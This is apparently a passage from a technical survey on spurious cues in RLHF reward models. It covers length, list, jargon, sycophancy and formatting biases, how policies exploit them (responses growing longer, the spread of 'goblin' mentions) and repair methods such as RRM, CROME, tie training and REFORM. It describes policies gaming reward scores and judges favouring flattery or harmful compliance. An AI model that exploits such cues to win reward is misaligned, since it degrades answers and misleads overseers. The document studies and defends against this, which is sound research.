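The judge can also be an existing reward model. The one used in *PIKA* (2025) selected from five responses to each prompt and chose the longest for 30.8% of prompts, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The chosen responses were only 7.5% longer on average, so length was a fairly weak cue there.

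Other pipelines skip the judging and always prefer the stronger model's response to the weaker one's. The label is wrong whenever the weaker model writes the better response. The weaker model's style also never wins, so p is zero for the rule "prefer whatever sounds like the stronger model". *DCRM* (2025) found that datasets labeled this way had the lowest share of differences in the features designers wanted to teach. The share was usually highest when both responses came from the same model and a reward model chose between them. A weak model's response can still be useful as the preferred one, since *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) reports that a model can learn from the difference in quality between two weak responses.

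A rare cue can still gain a lot of weight if the response containing it always wins. Zhang and colleagues removed every response with a list from a dataset, then added pairs in which a response with a list beat the same response without one. When these pairs made up 0.14% of the data, at most about 100 pairs, the reward model's preference for lists rose from 51% to 71.5%. At 0.7%, it reached 77.5%. The test had only 200 pairs, so each figure could be off by several points, but the increase is much larger than that.

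The usual tests can miss a reward model's preference for bold text. In the chat section of RewardBench, a standard test for reward models, Zhang and colleagues found that 1.44% of pairs had bold text only in the better response, and none had it only in the worse one. Always favouring bold text would therefore not lower a reward model's score on that section.

### Length as the first known shortcut

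The WebGPT reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with the length of responses to the same prompt, even though the imbalances that Singhal and colleagues measured look small. In the two-clue example, those imbalances would give length a weight of between 0.23 and 0.54. The model was right on only 61.5% of test pairs, so it had little information about quality to offset the effect of length. During training, its confidence stayed low on most pairs, and its confident predictions mostly followed length, including the overwhelming majority of its confident mistakes.

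Singhal and colleagues then balanced length by discarding pairs until the longer response won half the time at each difference in length. On WebGPT, the correlation fell to −0.13 and accuracy to 52.6%, barely above chance. Some loss of accuracy was inevitable because length still helped predict the test labels, but the model seems to have learned little else that predicted them. On Stack Exchange, the correlation almost disappeared, but the model was still 61.9% accurate, down from 70%. In the dataset with programmed contrasts, balancing lowered the correlation only from 0.67 to 0.62, perhaps because other cues that correlate with length remained.

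### Lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) examines five cues: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. The four reward models in the study were trained on the same public collection of preference pairs, so the researchers could compare the models' preferences with the data.

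In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one response was formatted as a list, it won 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, it won 54.4%. These figures don't isolate the effect of either cue, since a response with technical terms may also be more accurate. So Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite responses to add a cue, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that both would carry similar traces of rewriting. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per cue, and the majority decided.

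The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs on average. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed on more than 50%, which is worse than chance. The models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people, and the version with jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9%. They chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people chose them about as often, so this preference is a poor example of a shortcut. The reward models chose the flattering version less often than people did, while language models acting as judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

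Across the rewritten pairs, the cues had an average correlation of −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's. Bharadwaj and colleagues trace the models' preferences to imbalances in the training data. This explanation works best for jargon, which won slightly more often than not in training, although people disliked it when it was the main difference. It works less well for length and vagueness. These cues correlated about as strongly with the training labels as with people's choices on the rewritten pairs, so the data does not obviously favour them. The models may have picked up these preferences from related cues or before they trained on the pairs.

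Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried counterfactual augmentation. They took training pairs in which neither response had the cue and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected one. The new pairs therefore set a good response without the cue against a poor one with it, like the short and long responses in the two-clue example. They fine-tuned the reward models on 500 to 1,000 of these pairs per cue, with some ordinary examples added for lists and jargon. The changes are in percentage points:

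| Cue | Preference for the cue | Disagreement with people | 95% interval for disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to 11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to 18.7 |
| Lists | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to 14.9 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and RewardBench scores hardly changed. Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than chance. For lists and sycophancy, the models had not favoured the cue more than people did, and the new pairs made them favour it too little. The response with the cue is always the rejected one in these pairs, so a model can lower its loss by penalising the cue wherever it appears, much as BERT became less likely to predict entailment after training on swapped sentences.

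Later reward models show the same kind of overcorrection. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five on correct and incorrect solutions to maths problems. An older model did better when the correct solution was wordy. Several newer ones, trained on data selected to remove the preference for length, did worse, and sometimes chose a short wrong solution over a long correct one. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to the correct answer lowered the accuracy of all five models, by 22.6% on average. When the user suggested a wrong answer to questions that each model otherwise got right, the models preferred the wrong answer in 24% to 63% of cases.

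### The same answer in different words

Preference pairs rarely contain two versions of the same response, so training hardly penalises a model for scoring them differently. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) searched for pairs on which a reward model is unstable, meaning that it ranks the two responses correctly but reverses the order after a change that should not affect which is better.

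One method finds the words that most influence each score and has GPT-4o replace them with words of similar meaning, repeating this until the reward model's ranking flips. Another adds a warning to the better response ("This response may be harmful or misleading") and an endorsement to the worse one. Both methods reversed rankings in all four models tested, including two strong recent ones. The paper includes only pairs that flipped, so the models' 0% accuracy on altered pairs before any correction is not a failure rate. Some reversals may be reasonable, because a warning is a claim about the response.

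To look for the cause, the paper used sparse autoencoders, which re-express a model's activations as a large set of features with only a few active at a time. For one of the recent models, a classifier told paraphrased pairs from originals 94.6% of the time using these features and 50.9% of the time using the raw activations. The classifier may partly be recognising GPT-4o's wording, so this result doesn't show that the features caused the reversals. Suppressing the features is a better test. In the same model, it restored the correct order in 29.5% of the paraphrased pairs but reversed the order in 14.2% of the unaltered ones. The features seem to account for some of the instability, but they also carry information the model needs.

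Designers can add the missing comparisons as augmented pairs, as failures found by adversarial search, or as ties. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) uses ties to reduce reliance on such cues.

### What happens when a policy trains against the score

An NLI classifier's mistakes do not change which sentences people give it. A reward model's mistakes do change its inputs, because the policy learns to write whatever scores well. In the standard method, a penalty keeps the policy close to the model it started from, and the ideal result is

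new probability of a response ∝ old probability × e^(score / β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's responses contain a cue that adds 1 to the score without making the response better, and all other responses score the same. With β = 0.1, the cue multiplies the odds of such a response by e^10, or about 22,000, and 96% of the policy's responses end up containing it. A counterexample that was too rare to affect the reward model's training has become the normal case.

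Singhal and colleagues measured this effect with their WebGPT reward model. Training against it increased the average response length from 100 to 230 tokens. When they compared responses of similar length from before and after training, they found only 2% of the total gain in reward, so almost all of the gain came from writing more. The 2% is uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty, which kept the lengths closer together, the figure was 15%.

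A fixed set of test pairs cannot reliably predict such an outcome. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) proved that a fixed test set can give identical results for a correction that succeeds, one that shifts the policy to another cue, and one that makes the policy's responses worse, even if the tester knows the true quality of every response. They also trained a small language model with a penalty on length. Its responses shrank from 204 to 170 tokens, but it expressed more confidence and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 56% to 41%. Without the penalty, the same training left accuracy unchanged. Hedging takes extra words, and reward models tend to give it lower scores anyway, so the policy could shorten its responses by sounding more certain.

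A cue that the policy exploits can also spread into later training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how the company's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. The optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin", nearly 80 times as many per response as elsewhere. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, the reward meant to encourage this personality tended to score responses containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than responses to the same tasks without those words. OpenAI doesn't say whether this reward came from preference pairs, so the case is evidence about optimisation and not about how a reward model acquires a cue.

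The reward applied only to the Nerdy personality, but mentions of goblins increased at nearly the same relative rate in responses without that personality. OpenAI thinks reusing the models' own responses as training examples reinforced the habit, and it found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool against mentioning goblins.

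## Reward models: adding counterexample pairs, ties and discovered failures

OpenAI could remove the goblin reward because it knew which words to look for. Most designers don't have a full list of the cues their reward model relies on, so repair methods differ mainly in how they find examples missing from the original preference pairs.

One pair is enough to compare them. The prompt asks how long to boil an egg for a firm yolk. The preferred answer is a bulleted list that says ten minutes, and the rejected one is a shorter, plain sentence that says three minutes, which leaves the yolk runny. A reward model can rank these answers correctly by rewarding accuracy, length or bullets, so the pair alone doesn't train it to use accuracy rather than the other two.

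### Borrowing answers from other prompts

*RRM: Robust Reward Model Training Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2024) makes new pairs by moving answers between prompts. Suppose another prompt in the dataset asks for the capital of Australia and has two answers, a bulleted list and a plain sentence. Under the egg prompt, RRM can pair the egg list with the Canberra list and label the egg list the winner. It can also put both Canberra answers under the egg prompt and label them a tie, because neither is relevant.

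A tie counts as half a win for each answer. If m is the difference between the two scores, the loss is

−½ × [ln σ(m) + ln σ(−m)],

where σ(m) is the Bradley-Terry probability for a lead of m. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal. A reward model that gives the Canberra list a lead of 2 for its bullets has a loss of 1.13, so training pulls the two scores together.

RRM doesn't require anyone to name the cue or write new text, but it produces a lot of data. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2025) applied it to 42,537 preference pairs and got a training set of 340,296, eight times as many.

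The borrowed answers are also all off topic, so a model could fit every new pair by learning to ignore bullets in off-topic answers while still rewarding them in relevant ones. Shuffling alone never pairs a plain answer of ten minutes to the egg question with a bulleted answer of three.

### Editing one quality at a time

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) gets closer to that comparison with CROME, a method that uses a language model to edit the answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy or clarity, then rewrites an answer to change one of them. It might change "ten minutes" to "three minutes" in the egg list and keep the bullets, in which case the original list is labeled better than the edited one. It might also correct the plain sentence to "ten minutes", in which case the corrected sentence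 is labeled better than the original. Both answers in each pair have the same format, so bullets can't explain the label.

Edits rarely change only the intended quality. Making an answer clearer may also make it longer. CROME therefore places edited and original pairs under unrelated prompts and labels them as ties, much as RRM does. The answers still differ in length, but neither is useful for the new prompt. In a variant, the language model rewrites the rejected answer to match the content of the preferred one, and the two are labeled a tie. A plain sentence that says ten minutes would then tie with the list that says ten minutes. Before training, CROME discards new pairs that an ordinary reward model already ranks confidently and correctly.

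Srivastava and colleagues trained Gemma-2-9B-IT, a Google model with nine billion parameters, on the UltraFeedback preference data. These results are for models that read both responses together and pick one:

| Training data | UltraFeedback validation | RewardBench | reWordBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs | 74.6% | 81.2% | 60.0% |
| RRM | 75.2% | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| CROME | 74.0% | 87.8% | 72.7% |

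CROME came last on the in-distribution test in the first column. The last column, reWordBench, is the most informative about shortcuts. This benchmark changes prompts and responses in ways that should not affect which response is better, such as paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. CROME did best on 21 of the 23 kinds of change without having trained on them. reWordBench had not been released, so Srivastava and colleagues rebuilt it from its description and from correspondence with its creators.

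Models that score one response at a time improved less, from 61.5% with the original pairs to 65.7% with RRM and 69.8% with CROME. On the hard chat questions in RewardBench, this version of CROME scored 3.3 points lower than RRM. Most of CROME's advantage on RewardBench came from safety and reasoning questions.

Gemini, which writes the edits, can also add cues. Worsened answers always lose and improved ones always win, so if Gemini tends to make worsened answers vaguer or improved ones longer, those traits predict the label, much as mentions of swimming pools did in GPT-4's NLI data. Gemini's general style matters less because it appears in the winning answer of some pairs and the losing answer of others. The ties discourage the reward model from relying on either kind of cue, but only when the answers are paired with unrelated prompts.

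Srivastava and colleagues also tried a weaker editor, Gemma-3-27B-IT. CROME still beat RRM on reWordBench, but its lead shrank from 8.0 points to 3.2. They take this as a sign that CROME's strength comes from the method and not from the editor's knowledge. But the lead fell by more than half, so the quality of the edits clearly matters.

They also prove, for an idealised reward model, that the error in the learned reward grows only logarithmically with the number of irrelevant features. The proof assumes that edits are perfect and that changing a real quality never changes an irrelevant feature. Real edits often break that assumption, which is partly why they add the ties.

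### Ties decided by a coin toss

RRM and CROME use ties alongside other new pairs. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026) worked out the effect of ties alone. They analysed comparisons, whereas earlier theory on spurious correlations mostly covered classifiers that label one example at a time. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model and uses the change in the policy's own probabilities as the score.

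Their theory treats the score as a weighted sum of features and assumes that score differences stay small. For one real quality and one cue, let a and b be the winner's average lead in quality and in the cue. Let A and B be the averages of the squares of these leads, and C the average of their product. Up to a common factor, training then ends with

weight on the cue = (A × b − C × a) / (A × B − C²).

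The cue can gain weight either because winners have more of it on average (b is not zero) or because it correlates with the size of the quality difference (C is not zero).

Suppose bulleted answers win half of their comparisons with plain ones. They are 3 units better when they win and 1 unit worse when they lose. Counting bullets as 1 unit of the cue gives a = 2, b = 0, A = 5, B = 1 and C = 1. The weight on quality is then 0.5 and the weight on bullets is −0.5. Training pushes every pair towards the same lead in score, and a penalty on bullets does this by shrinking the large leads and enlarging the small ones. A designer who checked only how often bulleted answers won would not detect this problem, because the cue is balanced by that measure.

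As in the two-clue example, more pairs from the same source don't help. *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, a post by the same researchers, describes a test with a small neural network. When they reversed the cues, the network's accuracy was about 25%, whether it had trained on 2,000 or 128,000 pairs.

Tie training adds pairs of equally good answers that differ in the cue and picks each winner by a coin toss. For the egg prompt, the answer would be ten minutes in both the list and the plain sentence. Such pairs raise B and dilute the other averages in the formula. If ties make up a quarter of the data in the worked example, the weight on bullets shrinks from −0.5 to −0.35 when the tied answers differ by 1 unit of the cue, and to −0.11 when they differ by 3. The weight on quality falls only to 0.47 and 0.42, respectively. In the neural network test, using ties for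 a quarter of the data raised accuracy with reversed cues to about 70% once there were 32,000 pairs.

Moya and colleagues then used DPO to train Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small language model, to choose between two hotels. Features such as price, distance and star rating determined which hotel was better. In the training data, irrelevant details such as building age and lobby size correlated with quality at 0.99.

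| Training data | Same correlations | Correlations removed | Correlations reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs | 92% | 74% | 64% |
| 30% ties added, small differences in the details | 91% | 82% | 77% |
| 30% ties added, large differences in the details | 92% | 83% | 87% |

The last two rows use the same amount of data, so the larger differences account for the extra gain. The model in the last row did better with the correlations reversed than with them removed, although it should have done worse if it still favoured the irrelevant details. Training may have taught it to disfavour them slightly, or the reversed test may have been easier. The tests also vary the same details as the ties, so they don't measure how the model would handle a cue that the ties left out.

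*Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) points out that random labels also fail to cancel the bias in the ordinary pairs, though they add none of their own. That method instead labels its style pairs in one direction, chosen to cancel the average bias. This depends on a further assumption about the data, and it does not remove the weight that comes from the correlation between style and facts.

Designers who know the cue could add counterexamples instead, such as a plain answer that says ten minutes and beats a bulleted one that says three. According to *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF-trained AIs generalize better*, each counterexample reduces the weight on the cue more than a tie does. But ties also work on cues nobody has identified, as long as the tied answers happen to differ in them. It is hard, though, to find answers that are equally good. A reader of the post raised the case of a judge who can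 tell only which answers look good after careful inspection. The researchers agreed that tie training can't take a model beyond such a judge, although it can still make the model rely less on what looks good at a glance.

### Choosing which ties to add

Some ties do almost nothing. If the reward model already gives the two egg answers equal scores, the loss on the tie is at its minimum and the gradient is zero. In *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya and colleagues calculated how much a small increase in a tie's weight would change the model's reliance on cues. This influence is proportional to

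tanh(m / 2) × alignment.

As before, m is the difference between the two scores. The alignment measures how much the resulting change in the weights would reduce the model's reliance on the cues it currently uses, after the other weights have adjusted. The alignment can have the wrong sign, and the tie then makes the model rely on cues more.

Calculating the alignment takes a lot of compute for a large model, so they also tried choosing the ties with the largest score differences. If the differences between tied answers follow a suitable normal distribution, a tie's expected influence is proportional to m × tanh(m / 2), where m is the size of its score difference. A tie with a score difference of 2 then has about 300 times the expected influence of one with a difference of 0.1.

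In a model simple enough to calculate everything exactly, the predicted influence had the right sign for 99.8% of ties. They then trained Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the hotel task and on a task in which safe responses usually contained more emojis than unsafe ones. The table shows accuracy after they reversed the cues:

| Task | 500 random ties | 500 ties with the largest score differences |
|---|---|---|
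| Hotels | 74.6% | 92.1% |
| Emojis | 59.3% | 68.4% |

On the hotel task, 300 selected ties did better than 750 random ones. But the two responses in each emoji tie differ only in whether they contain emojis, and the test reverses only the emoji cue. The result shows that selecting ties makes a targeted repair more efficient, but leaves open whether the repair extends to other cues.

Selecting by score difference could also backfire on ordinary data. In these experiments, the researchers could change the irrelevant features without altering the relevant content. If an automatic edit accidentally changed "ten minutes" to "three minutes", a good reward model would give the two answers very different scores. The method would then rank this false tie near the top and train the model to ignore the error. Moya and colleagues acknowledge that they do not address how to build reliable ties.

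### Searching for answers the reward model gets wrong

A large score difference identifies a useful tie in an existing collection. Pathmanathan and Huang instead use the reward model to write new failures, in a method they call REFORM. It needs no list of cues, and it works on both sides of a pair:

- To find a good answer with a low score, a policy trained on the preferred answers proposes likely next words. At each step, the program picks one that lowers the reward model's score.
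- To find a bad answer with a high score, a policy trained with the preferences reversed proposes the words, and the program picks one that raises the score.

A second term in the choice is meant to keep the text fluent. For the egg prompt, the search might produce a curt answer that says ten minutes but scores below the original wrong answer, or a wrong answer that scores above the correct list. The search will tend to find counterexamples to whatever cue the reward model relies on, such as bullets.

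Pathmanathan and Huang trained Mistral 7B on two sets of preferences about helpful and harmless responses. They ran the search on the 5% of pairs with the lowest loss, because earlier work found that such pairs strongly influence what a reward model learns. The search added about 10% to each dataset, or roughly two new pairs for each selected one. They then retrained the reward model from scratch.

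| Dataset | Original pairs | After REFORM | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful-Harmless | 42,537 | 46,790 | 63.3% | 62.7% |
| PKU BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 68.8% | 67.0% |

Each accuracy comes from 512 test pairs, so the declines amount to about three and nine pairs. To test robustness, Pathmanathan and Huang had a different language model make responses wordier, repeat harmful phrases, misspell harmful words or put them in capitals. REFORM had not trained on any of these changes, which makes this a better test than one that reverses a known cue. On average, REFORM's accuracy fell less than that of the ordinary and RRM models, even though RRM used about seven times as much data. The exception was capital letters, where REFORM did slightly worse.

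REFORM assumes that each policy writes the kind of answer it is meant to, good or bad. If the policy meant to write good answers produces a bad one, the reward model may be right to score it low, but REFORM will train the reward model to score it high. Pathmanathan and Huang used Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 to check how often the generated answers fitted their intended class, but they trained on the answers without collecting new human labels, a step they recommend in practice.

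*One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) gets its negatives much more easily, by cutting answers short. An egg answer that stops after "Let's work through this step by step" opens like a solution but gives no cooking time. Labelling such fragments as wrong discourages a judge from giving credit for the opening alone. It doesn't teach the judge to reject a complete, well-presented answer that wrongly gives the time as three minutes, so the method covers a much narrower failure than REFORM's search.

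### Reweighting the pairs or changing the loss

Designers can also keep the original pairs and change how much each one counts. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DynaCF*, use simple rules to remove bullets, repetition and other surface features from the preferred answer. During training, they regularly check how much this changes the reward model's score. The weight of a pair is

max(0.1, 1 − s),

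where s is the average change in the preferred answer's lead, plus a penalty if the ranking flips. If the egg list leads the wrong answer by 1.5 with bullets and by 0.9 without them, s is 0.6 and the pair counts for 0.4 of an ordinary one.

Two Qwen3 models were trained on HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences. The hard part of the RM-Bench test contains wrong answers that look attractive on the surface.

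| Model | RM-Bench overall | RM-Bench hard | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary training | 69.0% | 41.3% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, DynaCF | 73.1% | 50.0% | 85.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, ordinary training | 72.2% | 49.8% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaCF | 74.2% | 54.4% | 87.5% |

The 8.7-point improvement on the hard pairs only takes the smaller model from worse than chance to exactly chance. The model seems to have stopped favouring the attractive wrong answers without learning to recognise the right ones. This may be a limit of reweighting, which can weaken the evidence for a shortcut but can't supply a counterexample that the data lacks. The test also mostly covers the kinds of surface features that the rules remove.

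When Liu and colleagues calculated the weights once, before training, the reward model had not yet learned which cues to use, and the smaller model scored 66.4% on RM-Bench, worse than with no reweighting. They also trained on the stripped answers as additional winners. The average over three benchmarks fell from 74.9% to 74.4% or 73.8%, depending on how much these pairs counted. In these pairs, a stripped list giving ten minutes still beats a plain sentence giving three, so they contain no counterexample to the bullet rule either.

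Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025), in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, leave the data alone and change the loss. Their method, PRISM, needs a measurement for each suspected cue, such as a word count or a language model's rating of tone. It makes two changes:

- It subtracts an amount from the preferred answer's lead before calculating the loss. The amount is largest when the two answers have similar cues, so training demands a bigger lead on pairs where the cues can't explain the label.
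- It adds a penalty proportional to the square of the correlation between each cue and the scores in a batch.

A correlation of 0.72 with length, as in Singhal and colleagues' WebGPT model, would contribute 0.52 to the penalty before weighting. But a good reward model's scores may correlate with length because better answers sometimes need more words, so pushing the correlation to zero could cause the kind of overcorrection that Fein and colleagues found in newer reward models. Ye and colleagues report that PRISM improves accuracy on several out-of-distribution preference datasets and makes policies depend less on shortcuts. Unlike REFORM's search, PRISM can penalise only the cues that designers think to measure.

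### Using the repaired score to choose responses

Pathmanathan and Huang also used their REFORM model's scores to choose the best of 16 responses, to train a policy by reinforcement learning, and to label pairs for DPO. In each case, Gemini rated the responses as no more harmful than those obtained with the original reward model, and usually slightly less harmful. The text remained about as readable, but the DPO policy's responses became slightly less varied. Pathmanathan and Huang stopped reinforcement learning early, so the policy had limited opportunity to exploit the reward model's remaining errors.

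Srivastava and colleagues used CROME to choose among responses from Gemma-2-9B-IT, but did not train a policy with it. When each reward model chose from 32 responses, GPT-4 preferred CROME's choice for 45% of prompts and RRM's for 22%, with ties on the rest. GPT-4's judgements may be biased towards formatting, since GPT-4 Turbo strongly favoured bold text and lists in Zhang and colleagues' tests.

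A test on harmful prompts gives a less flattering picture. The table shows how often the chosen response complied with a harmful request:

| Responses to choose from | Ordinary reward model | RRM | CROME |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32.8% | 32.5% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 38.5% | 38.2% | 36.4% |
| 32 | 42.1% | 41.7% | 39.4% |

CROME did best regardless of how many responses the models chose from, and with 32 responses it refused harmless requests about as often as the other two. But all three reward models chose harmful responses more often when they had more to choose from. The increase was slower with CROME but still occurred, so its scores still tended to favour compliance on some harmful prompts.
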